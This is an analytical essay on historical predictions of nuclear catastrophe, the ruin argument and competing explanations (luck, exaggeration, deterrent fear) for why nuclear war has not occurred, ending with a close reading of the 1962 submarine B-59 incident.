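# Nuclear weapons and the fear of civilizational ruin: what the record confirms and what it implies for AI

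## What people feared from nuclear weapons, and the argument from ruin

The United States dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In *The Missiles of 1962*, the political scientist Katzenstein (2025) recalls that experts in the late 1940s thought civilization might not survive much longer. They would have been astonished that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Few predictions of civilizational ruin can be checked against such a long record, so this one is relevant to newer fears of the same kind, including those about artificial intelligence.

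The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union built thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei. Their yields reached megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT), about a thousand times those of 1945. Both countries then put them on ballistic missiles, which cross between continents in about half an hour, rather than the hours a bomber needs, and can't be recalled as a bomber can. By Katzenstein's figures, the American arsenal grew from about 7,000 weapons in 1958 to 20,000 in 1960 and 31,000 in 1967, although Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had estimated in 1964 that about 400 would kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. At the peak, in the 1980s, the two militaries held about 70,000 warheads.

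The world total is now far lower. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The states had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The estimate for military stockpiles rose by roughly 130 in a year.

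### The predictions and their dates

In 1951, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". The first was "the end of human life, perhaps of all life on our planet". The second was a reversion to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, and the third was a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons of war. None of the three had happened by 2000. The political scientist Mueller (2018) quotes Russell's prediction in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*.

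Russell's exception for unforeseeable events is a weak defense of his forecast. Winston Churchill suggested in 1955 that terror might keep the peace, so at least one contemporary foresaw something like the world that followed. Readers also learn very little from a forecast that any surprise can excuse.

Four years later, in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine co-signatories, most of them physicists, wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Russell gave no date this time. The danger they described was fallout. A large bomb that explodes near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and these sink back over a very wide area. They added that experts considered the worst results possible, though none called them certain, and that nobody could be sure of escaping them. They did write that the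 combatants in any future world war would "certainly" use nuclear weapons, but they did not estimate the odds of such a war.

They also distinguished between disasters from which the world might recover and what they feared most, a loss with no recovery at all. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. They counted the loss of great cities among the "minor disasters" of a hydrogen-bomb war, and wrote that if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover in the course of a few centuries.

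C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, predicted that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years if governments failed to agree on limits. That condition is easy to miss at second hand. Mueller reports that in 1960 Snow proclaimed it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Snow did use that word, but *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* presents two alternatives. In the first, governments accept limits on nuclear arms, starting with a halt to tests, and live with the "finite risk" which that involves. In the second, they reach no agreement on tests, the American-Soviet race accelerates, other countries join in, and China and several more states have a stock of bombs within six years. Only in the second case did Snow say that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He reasoned statistically that if enough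 states make enough weapons, some will explode "through accident, or folly, or madness".

Snow's prediction was also modest beside Russell's three possibilities. A few bombs could go off, terrible as that would be, without causing a world war, let alone the end of civilization. His condition also did not come fully true. According to WNYC's *Herman Kahn on World Annihilation, 1965* (2012), a radio archive's note on a speech to journalists, China had tested a device by 1965, but India was still debating and other capable countries were hesitating or had decided against the bomb. The quiet decade after Snow's prediction is therefore weak evidence against his conditional claim, but better evidence against a belief he shared with many others, that countries able to build the bomb would soon do so. John F. Kennedy, for example, spoke of "ten, 15, or 20" nuclear-capable countries by the next election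 when he was campaigning for president in 1960.

Herman Kahn, an American physicist and strategist known for analysing how a nuclear war might go, shared the pessimists' view of the danger but not of the outcome. Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, held that the world needed arms control to reach 1975 and later years "without a major catastrophe". He roughly ranked five ways a war could start by probability and put accident first, which included false alarms, unauthorized acts, and mechanical or human error. He thought a false alarm alone was unlikely to cause a war, provided that neither side built forces that reacted quickly and could not be recalled. He saw a greater danger in a chain of misreadings, in which one side takes a precaution on an ambiguous warning and the other side mistakes it for preparation for an attack. The other side then takes precautions of its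 own, which seem to confirm the original alarm.

Yet Kahn did not expect such a war to end humanity. He wrote that the weapons of 1960 were not world-destroying machines "or even close to being such devices", and that it was more feasible for a country to survive and recover from a war than most people thought. By 1965 he called the outlook safer and calmer than five years before. In *The Year 2000*, a talk from the late 1960s that survives in a rough transcript, he said that a major nuclear war had become very difficult to get into, which he had not thought true of the 1950s, but that his confidence in the decade ahead was shrinking each year.

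The warnings continued after the 1960s. Mueller also cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, who in 1979 saw the world moving "ineluctably" toward strategic nuclear war, and the writer Jonathan Schell, who in 1982 presented the choice as extinction or the abolition of nuclear weapons. Mueller concludes about the warnings as a whole, "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated."

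### The argument from ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so no later gain can make up for it. In the nuclear case, it means the end of civilization or humanity. By this definition, destroying three capitals would be a catastrophe but not ruin.

The ruin argument concerns dangers that people run again and again. Suppose that every year carries the same chance p of ruin, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting through n years is

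(1 − p)^n

For any p above zero, the chance of survival tends to zero as n grows. A risk of 1% a year leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a century. The benefits of taking the risk do not change this result, because they accumulate only until ruin ends them all. On this argument, people must avoid a repeated risk of ruin even when it is small each time and the benefits are large.

Strategists of the period reasoned in much the same way. The host who introduced Kahn at the talk on the year 2000 credited him with saying that a chance of 1 in 50, evidently per year, comes to 50% by the end of the century, and that this "is too great a risk to be borne". The arithmetic is right, since the formula gives a 51% chance of survival over 33 years.

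In his 1960 article, Kahn had used an analogy instead. A ball balanced on top of a cup stays there when given a small push, so an analyst who examines all the likely pushes will conclude that it is stable. But given enough time in an uncontrolled setting, an improbable push will eventually knock it off. Kahn was describing a world where many states had nuclear weapons, and he warned that the analogy might be both apt and misleading.

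The same article contains some evidence that people do weigh ruin differently from a very large loss. Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, buried deep underground, that would automatically destroy the earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. It would be meant to deter attacks by threatening unacceptable retaliation, and on most counts it would do this better than the real weapons. It would be more frightening, cheaper, harder to disable, and even less likely to go off by accident than a dispersed missile force. Kahn reported that in two years of briefings, senior officers and civilians rejected it, and the only people who found it attractive were some intellectuals, including scientists and engineers. He inferred that governments would consider a weaker deterrent if its failure would do less harm. That is the ruin argument applied to a choice of weapons, although the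 briefings were not a controlled experiment, and Kahn thought that officers also disliked the machine because it could create a rival service.

The formula alone is not enough to support the argument, because it assumes that p stays constant. If p falls fast enough, the chance of survival does not tend to zero. For example, a risk that begins at 1% a year and halves every decade leaves about an 82% chance of never suffering ruin. The argument therefore applies to a risk that people leave unchanged, and working steadily to lower the risk can be an answer, as can abstention.

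The argument also depends on there being a safer alternative, and Kahn doubted that there was one. Staying out of the arms race "can also be dangerous", he wrote, because a country that cut its forces might invite a surprise attack or give in to threats. If every available course carries some risk of ruin, the formula counts against all of them, and the choice depends on which has the smallest p and the best prospect of reducing it.

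A broader objection is that the ruin argument cannot be sound as stated, because the same reasoning would have forbidden many technologies that turned out safe or beneficial. Nobody can show that the chance of disaster from a powerful new technology is exactly zero.

### Four claims, and what would vindicate them

People tend to accept or reject the nuclear fear whole. Its authors, though, disagreed about its parts, and the evidence may bear out some parts and not others. It helps to separate four claims:

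1. A nuclear war could start, even by mistake.
2. Such a war was likely within decades.
3. It would be ruin.
4. Precaution could reduce the danger.

In 1960 Kahn thought that war could begin by accident and that a major catastrophe would come without arms control, but he denied that existing weapons could bring ruin. Russell and Einstein treated ruin as a serious possibility and left open how likely war was. Even Mueller, who thinks the danger was vastly exaggerated, grants that disasters were possible and that a healthy appreciation of them improved strategy and safety practices. All of them expected precaution to do some good, but they differed over which kind. Snow wanted to begin with a test ban. Russell and Einstein wanted to abolish war, and they regarded any ban on the weapons as only a first step because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out.

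Whether such a fear was vindicated cannot depend only on whether the feared event happened. If humanity had died out, nobody would be left to confirm that Russell was right. Snow also described the disaster so that his audience would choose the other course, and Russell and Einstein hoped that people who understood the peril might avert it. If a warning succeeds in this way, the event that would have confirmed it does not happen.

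The absence of such a war does not settle the matter either, because a world in real danger could easily have avoided one so far. At a steady risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without ruin would be about 44%. Russell saw this difficulty after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In McMaster University's text of *The Last Essay*, he wrote that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had lost his nerve at the last moment and "allowed the world to live till the next crisis", then asked, "Can we count on this always happening?" The peaceful years are still evidence against a very high risk. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 1 in 5,000, so anyone who thought the risk was that high in 1945 should have lowered their estimate by now.

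A fairer test is whether the danger was real, judged by evidence that these writers mostly did not have. The claim that war could start by mistake gains support if archives and accident reports show workable ways for this to happen. The claim that war was likely depends on how often the world came near it and how much had to go right each time. The claim that war would bring ruin depends on the physics of fallout, fire and climate and on how societies recover, and the claim about precaution needs cases in which a particular measure changed what happened. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Proof that the world came within minutes of war in 1962 would not show that the war would have ended civilization or that Russell was right about the year 2000.

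## Three explanations of why the feared war has not come

Some scholars credit luck for the absence of nuclear war, others think people exaggerated the danger from the start, and still others hold that the fear itself made governments careful. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) doubts that anyone knows why there has been none. He points out that historians cannot agree on what caused the First World War, although it left millions of pages of documents. The absence of a war is harder still to explain. But the three explanations predict different things about what the archives contain, so evidence can favour one over another.

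### Luck

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and misjudgment or misperception nearly led to their use. It leaves out weapons accidents, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, because it attributes the escalation there to strategic hedging on both sides. It attributes five of the 13 cases at least partly to escalating conflict. Three more began with faults in warning systems or with a training tape that operators mistook for a real attack. The remaining causes included espionage, a coup and a research rocket that looked like a missile.

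Lewis and colleagues' main finding is that on several occasions an individual kept these incidents from escalating, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. This challenges the usual account, in which fear of retaliation and a shared set of rules kept the peace. If the rules called for a step toward war and somebody declined to take it, the rules were not what prevented escalation. Another person on duty, or the same person on a worse night, might have followed them. They ask how long such judgments can go on favouring caution, and whether they would do so in every nuclear-armed country.

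A sceptic can read the same cases as evidence that safeguards worked. States put people between the sensors and the weapons because people can doubt what a machine reports. If almost any trained officer would have hesitated, the hesitation was one of those safeguards, not luck. Showing that it was luck would take evidence that the restraint was unusual, for example that a colleague in the same room wanted to act.

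The list has other limits. Four of the 13 cases fall in October and November 1962, so they are not 13 independent tests of the system. Lewis and colleagues concede that the known cases may be all there are or a small part of a much larger total, and that little is public about China or North Korea. They add that the United States and the United Kingdom should not be judged more dangerous merely because they disclose more. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that a fuller list of public cases can help set a lower bound on nuclear risk, since secrecy hides others. He is right about the number of incidents, but the chance of war also depends on how likely each incident was to escalate, which a longer list does not establish.

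Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, gave a reason to expect such incidents even from careful organizations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he took a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from industrial accidents and applied it to nuclear forces. Perrow called a system complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled when one step follows another too fast for anyone to stop a failure from spreading. Systems with both properties will sometimes fail through a combination of small faults that no one foresaw. Extra safeguards help less than one would hope, because each alarm or backup can also interact with the other parts. Organizations also learn badly from such failures when the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet.

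*The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Sagan thought the cases he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", because the archival work was so difficult. Even if he was right, the risk may still have fallen, as the post's title indicates. A harder problem for Sagan is that no accident has yet set off a nuclear explosion. This is only weak evidence against his theory, because the theory does not specify how often such systems should fail. For the same reason, it cannot be used to estimate how large the danger was.

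*The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) is about overconfidence in the control of nuclear crises. How close a crisis came to nuclear use does not show how well the participants controlled it. Two drivers may both stop a metre from a cliff, one because she braked in time and the other because his skidding car hit a rock. Similarly, a crisis may have stayed well short of war by chance, while the participants may have had a more frightening one under control throughout.

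The distinction also helps avoid attributing every peaceful outcome to luck. In a later article, *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) offered what he called the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck. Political and military leaders had long acknowledged such luck, but scholars had not accounted for it. The luck view needs some such definition to be testable. A crisis that would have ended peacefully under almost any leader is poor evidence for that view, however alarming it looked.

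If luck explains the peace, historians should keep finding serious incidents as archives open, including in countries that have disclosed little. They should also find that some of these incidents ended well only because someone broke a rule or a damaged part happened to hold. This explanation makes a strong case for precaution, because it means the arrangements did not produce the good outcome and the yearly chance of war, p, is still roughly what it was. The chance of avoiding war for n years is then (1 − p)^n.

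Lewis and colleagues instead define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. They call the nuclear risk high because the consequences are so serious and the probability is above zero and higher than most people had thought. The ruin argument starts from an objection they quote in a note, by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, that multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a common mishap.

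In 1955, according to the same report, an Army office proposed that the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb detonating by accident inside the United States was 1 in 100,000 a year, and that for an atomic bomb it was 1 in 125. If the second figure is also annual, it allows about a one-in-three chance of an explosion within 50 years. A single accidental explosion would not ruin civilization unless someone mistook it for an attack.

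### Exaggeration

Mueller thinks that a third world war was unlikely with or without nuclear weapons, and that the weapons were at most extra insurance against it. The leaders of the major powers had just lived through a catastrophic war that most of them had tried to avoid, and he sees little reason to think they needed nuclear weapons to deter them from another. In his view, the Soviet Union hoped for revolutions abroad but never seriously considered attacking the United States or Western Europe. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the documents extensively and concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant because the enemy did not want to start a major war. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing Soviet power, wrote in 1987 that he had never believed the Soviet leaders wanted to overrun Western Europe.

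This is good evidence about deliberate aggression, but it has much less bearing on the chain of misreadings that worried Kahn. Gavin also gives a reason to doubt that the weapons hardly mattered. He thinks the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which were among the worst moments of the Cold War, would have been unlikely without them.

In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the close calls since 1945, both alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents, and concluded that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible, prudent and careful. An AI-generated abstract of the article gives totals of 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, though Tertrais may not have divided them that way.

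Tertrais considered far more episodes than Lewis and colleagues and was much less alarmed, so their dispute must be about how to interpret incidents, not how many there were. An incident looks like a near miss to a reader who focuses on what went wrong, but may not to one who counts the safeguards that still stood between the fault and an explosion. The second reading assumes that those safeguards were independent and would have worked, and Sagan's argument about complex systems is a reason to doubt that assumption.

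Gavin criticizes nuclear forecasts that proved wrong. By 1947, many considered a third world war with nuclear weapons all but inevitable. Later, experts expected dozens of smaller states to build the bomb, and later still some thought a terrorist detonation on American soil nearly certain. Gavin compares Iraq and Iran, whose weapons programmes so alarmed Washington in the 2000s, with China under Mao Zedong. Mao had fought American forces in Korea and talked irresponsibly about prevailing in a nuclear war, but the United States came to tolerate a nuclear-armed China, which built few weapons and soon became a de facto ally.

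Gavin only partly agrees with Mueller. He thinks that people exaggerated the threats after the Cold War, but he also reports that declassified documents show the earlier crises were "far more unstable and dangerous than we had thought". Being wrong about how a danger will develop doesn't mean a forecaster is wrong that it exists.

Mueller also argues that the alarm did harm. He puts the cost of the American arsenal during the Cold War at $5–10 trillion. He blames the fear that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries for devastating economic sanctions on Iraq and North Korea and for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he says killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had already claimed in *Atomic Obsession* (2009) that efforts to keep "rogue states" from getting the bomb caused far more deaths than all nuclear detonations in history.

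The trillions went into building the weapons, which was close to the opposite of what Snow and Russell recommended, and that spending came more from fear of the Soviet Union than from fear of nuclear war. The invasion of Iraq is a better example of harm from nuclear fear, because its advocates did appeal to a nuclear danger. But Gavin disputes the motive even there, arguing that the United States opposed proliferation mainly because a nuclear-armed opponent, however weak, could deter it from acting as it wished.

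Judging whether a precaution was worth taking also means weighing the deaths it caused against the deaths it could be expected to prevent. A policy that cut by one in a thousand the chance of a war that would kill 500 million people would save 500,000 lives on average. The Iraq war still fails that test if, as Mueller notes, Saddam Hussein had shelved his weapons programmes years earlier. Mueller's example shows that people can invoke a catastrophic risk to justify a harmful policy that does little to reduce it, and anyone who argues from such a risk needs to guard against that.

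In *Dismissing Doomsday*, a mostly admiring review of Mueller's book, the historian Gerard DeGroot complained that Mueller overstates his case and attacks one obsession with another. DeGroot also observed that Mueller relies on classical deterrence to argue that small nuclear powers pose little danger. Mueller's position is therefore less consistent than it first appears, since he considers the weapons unnecessary for keeping peace between the superpowers but relies on the fear of retaliation to keep a new nuclear state in check.

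If the exaggeration view is right, we should find in the records that restraint was ordinary, that leaders looked for ways out early, and that several working checks remained even in the worst incidents. The benefits of precautions would then have to outweigh their drawbacks, as with any other policy. Mueller does not reject all precautions, and he recommends smaller arsenals and fewer dangerous strategies. But a small danger in any one year is not enough to defeat the ruin argument. Mueller would also have to show that the danger was negligible over centuries or falling fast, or that the precautions were even riskier.

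### Waltz and Sagan on caution

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, also thought the fear exaggerated, but for almost the opposite reason to Mueller's, because he believed that nuclear weapons made war unlikely. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that their gradual spread might make the world more stable. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope for a quick victory or a bearable defeat, but a leader who attacks a nuclear-armed state could lose whole cities even if only a few warheads get through, and few political goals are worth that. In Gavin's summary of this view, states might push their claims to a certain point but would back off far short of nuclear war.

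Sagan debated this with Waltz for many years, including in a joint book in the 1990s. He argued that Waltz had described how leaders reason, but that large organizations manage the weapons. Military organizations follow routines that nobody designed for the crisis at hand, and some of their officers may favour striking a rival before it grows stronger. They may also leave their own weapons vulnerable to attack. Even a leader who dreads war may therefore command forces that are likely to cause an accident or tempt an enemy to attack. New nuclear states would face these problems with less experience and often less stable governments.

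Waltz and Sagan could both be right, since Waltz mainly explains why no leader has chosen nuclear war and Sagan is mainly concerned with how one might start without such a choice. They disagree mainly about whether leaders' caution affects the thousands of people and machines below them. Fear can stop a president from ordering an attack, but it has no effect on a faulty switch. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog for specialists, similarly argues that deterrence, diplomacy and arms control do not explain why accidents have caused no nuclear explosion, and neither does the sense of common humanity that has led some people to avert a close call.

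Waltz's claim that a small force is enough has also drawn criticism. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four recent books on nuclear strategy, describes an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a small arsenal is useful in peacetime but dangerous once fighting begins. An enemy it might have deterred in peacetime then has a strong motive to destroy it first, and a chance of succeeding. If they are right, the caution Waltz describes is real but weakens during war, when a country needs it most.

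### A fear that did its work

In November 1945, the economist Jacob Viner speculated that "universal recognition" that war might bring nuclear strikes could make statesmen and peoples determined to avoid it. This is an early version of the third explanation, that the danger was real and people escaped it because they were afraid.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in 1986, when he wrote that the weapons had brought "great security and enormous insecurity" together. According to an explainer by the think tank Defense Priorities, nuclear war is always possible and would be terrible, but it is also highly unlikely because people anticipate the terror. The argument begins with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Once both sides have it, neither can win a nuclear war. A conventional war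 between them could turn nuclear, so both have reason to avoid that too.

One difficulty with this reasoning is that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if retaliation would destroy the state making it. Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist who did much to clarify this problem, argued that a state can instead take steps that raise the chance of events getting out of hand, and that the side less willing to run this shared risk will back down. Deterrence between nuclear powers thus depends partly on the possibility of a war that nobody chooses.

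This makes it harder to credit fear with the peace, because the fear worked only insofar as the danger was real. *Just Like Yesterday?* adds that if both sides take such risks at once, war becomes more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But it also finds some support for Jervis in the critics' own books, because fear of unintended escalation does seem to restrain states that can destroy each other.

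The same critics also object that governments did not behave as if they believed the theory. Leaders who thought victory impossible should have stopped racing for better weapons, worried less about allies and avoided most crises. The superpowers did none of these things consistently. The critics still concede that nuclear weapons have made major war between nuclear-armed states less likely. Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles may again make it possible to destroy an enemy's forces before they can be used, which would weaken the restraint.

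Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case of restraint. Nuclear-armed states have fought enemies who had no nuclear weapons and have not used theirs. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributed this to a norm. She argued that leaders, soldiers and the public came to regard nuclear use as something a decent state does not do, whatever its military value. Schelling, looking back on 60 years without nuclear use, also gave much of the credit to a shared convention against it. Mueller argues instead that conventional weapons could attack almost any target about as effectively. Cases where commanders saw a military use for the bomb but political leaders refused on other grounds could help distinguish the norm from Mueller's explanation.

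Even if fear did restrain governments, it does not follow that the predictions of ruin helped to prevent it. Viner could see without any prophecy that a country which started a nuclear war might lose its own cities, and the leaders who received reports of the hydrogen-bomb tests hardly needed Russell to frighten them. A prediction defeats itself only if somebody acts on the warning and so makes the event less likely. Mueller grants a little of this in his concession about strategy and safety practices. The taboo is perhaps the most plausible way the predictions could have had more effect, because a norm depends on what the public believes about the weapons.

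The explanation is also easy to abuse, because any peaceful year can be cited as proof that the fear worked, just as it can be cited as proof of luck. Pelopidas challenges the common assumption that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically produces a fear that deters, and he used French archives on the Cuban missile crisis to examine how officials had understood the crisis. To confirm that fear prevented war, such records should show leaders who held back and gave dread or revulsion as the reason at the time, not only in memoirs. The most dangerous incidents should also be those where fear had the least influence, such as mechanical failures and false readings.

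This explanation has a different practical lesson from the other two. If fear lowered the yearly risk, that risk depends on what people believe, and a public that takes the decades without nuclear war as proof that the warnings were foolish may remove one of the reasons it has not happened. It also doesn't follow that the present arrangements are good enough. Tannenwald credits restraint with a great deal but does not trust it to last. *Foreign Affairs* published several replies alongside Mueller's 2018 article, and according to its editor, Gideon Rose, she called such complacency dangerous and asked why anyone would keep playing Russian roulette after so many near misses.

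### Where the explanations part

Lewis and colleagues disagree with Tertrais about how near war came. Deciding between them requires asking, for each incident, which further steps would have led to a launch and who or what stood in the way. The third explanation is compatible with either answer, because fear may have kept leaders far from war or stopped them only when they were very close to it.

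Mueller thinks that people have overstated both the effects of nuclear weapons and the chance of their use, while Lewis and colleagues suspect that official planners understated the effects. Both the ruin argument and Jervis's account of deterrence depend on how bad a nuclear war would be, but in different ways. On Jervis's account, leaders need only believe that a war would be unbearable in order to avoid it. The ruin argument holds only if there really would be no recovery from such a war.

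The three explanations differ on how likely nuclear war was. Mueller takes the decades without one as a sign that the risk was low, while those who credit luck think war could have been avoided for that long even if the risk was high. If fear lowered the risk over time, no single yearly probability describes the whole period, and the safety of recent years would be weak evidence about the risk in 1962.

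The explanations differ on whether precaution helped. On the luck view, much of what governments counted as precaution failed when it was needed, and individuals made up for it. Mueller thinks that any success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was modest and might well have happened anyway. To show that precaution helped, those who credit fear need to identify specific measures that people adopted because they were afraid and that changed the outcome of an incident.

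## How near the crises of 1962 and 1983 came to nuclear war

Listing the steps still missing is a more informative way to judge how close a crisis came to nuclear war than counting minutes, as popular accounts often do. The list covers the steps to a nuclear explosion, then those to general war, meaning a large nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. For each step, it also helps to ask how good the evidence is about what stopped it.

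If k steps remained, the chance of general war from that point was

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of a step, given that all the earlier ones had happened. Four steps with even chances leave about a 6% chance of war, but a single step with a chance of 1 in 100 leaves only 1%, so a count of steps alone can mislead. The steps also affect one another. A captain who thinks war has begun is more likely to order a launch, and the officer who receives the order is more likely to obey if he thinks so too. Historians can rarely put numbers on these chances, but the list at least makes clear what they disagree about.

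### Submarine B-59

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, along with a naval blockade that he called a quarantine, and Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. The most dangerous day of the crisis was probably 27 October, when a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, and American warships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface.

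B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had left northern Russia on 1 October to set up a base at the Cuban port of Mariel. The US Navy did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The boats were unsuited to tropical water. One submariner wrote in his diary of heat, bad air, a shortage of fresh water, rashes and weight losses of 30 to 40 per cent.

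The US Navy had a procedure for making submarines surface. Its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them was supposed to come up heading east. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt for B-59, acknowledged 40 years later that the charges might have sounded very different to its crew.

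In the best-known account of what followed, the worst moment came aboard the submerged submarine B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio-intercept unit, gave this account to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". By his account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, and decided to surface.

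Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012, which the National Security Archive (2022) presented alongside the other testimony. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, thought the American ships and aircraft around him were attacking, and concluded that war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

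The submarine was further from firing its torpedo in Ketov's account than in Orlov's. Orlov describes a submerged boat that could have fired as soon as the crew had readied the torpedo. In Ketov's account, the boat was on the surface with flat batteries, so it first had to dive, and someone had to carry the order below. But Ketov's account gives more support to the view that luck explains the absence of nuclear war, because he credits the outcome partly to a blocked stairway, while Orlov credits the captain's self-control and a conversation with two colleagues.

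Neither man saw what happened on the tower, and Ketov was not aboard. Savitsky had died before the story became public. That leaves Arkhipov, whose only known public statement was a talk in Moscow in 1997, in which he was plainly trying to protect the navy's reputation. He used the word "nuclear" only to refer to the headline of a newspaper article by Mozgovoi, which he resented. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. He then said that the commander could have ordered a dive by instinct, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. Arkhipov did not mention his own part, saying only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the boat was not under attack.

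This is weaker than a confirmation, but it came from a witness with good reason to play the incident down. The other early document, a report the submarine commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962, is less useful. It mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret, which is plausible, but the report would look the same if nothing had happened.

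A popular version makes Arkhipov's part more dramatic. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Savitsky and the political officer agreed to launch, which would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov's presence gave him a say and he prevented it. Neither Orlov nor Ketov described such a vote. If there was none, Arkhipov did something more ordinary but no less valuable when he recognized a signal and talked a frightened colleague down. Another officer might have done the same, but it probably helped that Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff.

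This correction doesn't rule out that someone came close to launching. Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. The National Security Archive reports that Savitsky's order went no further than the tower, but in the same posting it still writes that he "came close" to using the torpedo.

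In Ketov's version, the crew still had to receive the order, dive, prepare the torpedo and fire it, and Savitsky had to remain convinced throughout. Since nobody had holed the hull, firing would also have exceeded his instructions, unless he thought the start of a war had overridden them.

A general war would have followed only if Kennedy had answered the loss of American ships with nuclear weapons and Khrushchev had replied in kind. There is little evidence of whether they would have done so, beyond how they behaved that week when the provocations were smaller. Kennedy did not retaliate when the U-2 was shot down. But a nuclear attack on the fleet would have been far harder to leave unanswered, and he would have had no quick way to learn that one exhausted captain had acted alone.

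### What Washington did not know about Cuba

American intelligence also never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to another posting by the National Security Archive (2022). Some were for tactical weapons, short-range arms that Soviet troops could have used against a landing. The United States was assembling forces to invade the island at the time.

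Had Kennedy ordered an invasion, American troops would have faced an army with nuclear weapons that their commanders did not know about. The next step toward nuclear war would have been for Soviet troops to use those weapons. In *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali reported that Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to do so without its approval, and repeated the ban on 27 October. The officer in charge of the warheads later wrote that "only madmen" could start a war with tactical nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. Moscow's cabled orders are better evidence than his remark, which was easy to make afterwards. Even so, an order from Moscow might not have restrained a unit that was under bombardment and had lost contact with its superiors.

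Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president had put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at between one in three and even. There are several reasons not to treat this as a measurement. The figure comes from Sorensen's recollection, published after Kennedy's death. It concerned war, which need not have become nuclear at once. Kennedy was also partly forecasting his own behaviour, since he would decide whether to invade. He did not know about the tactical warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, which should have raised his estimate, or how badly Khrushchev wanted a way out, which should have lowered it.

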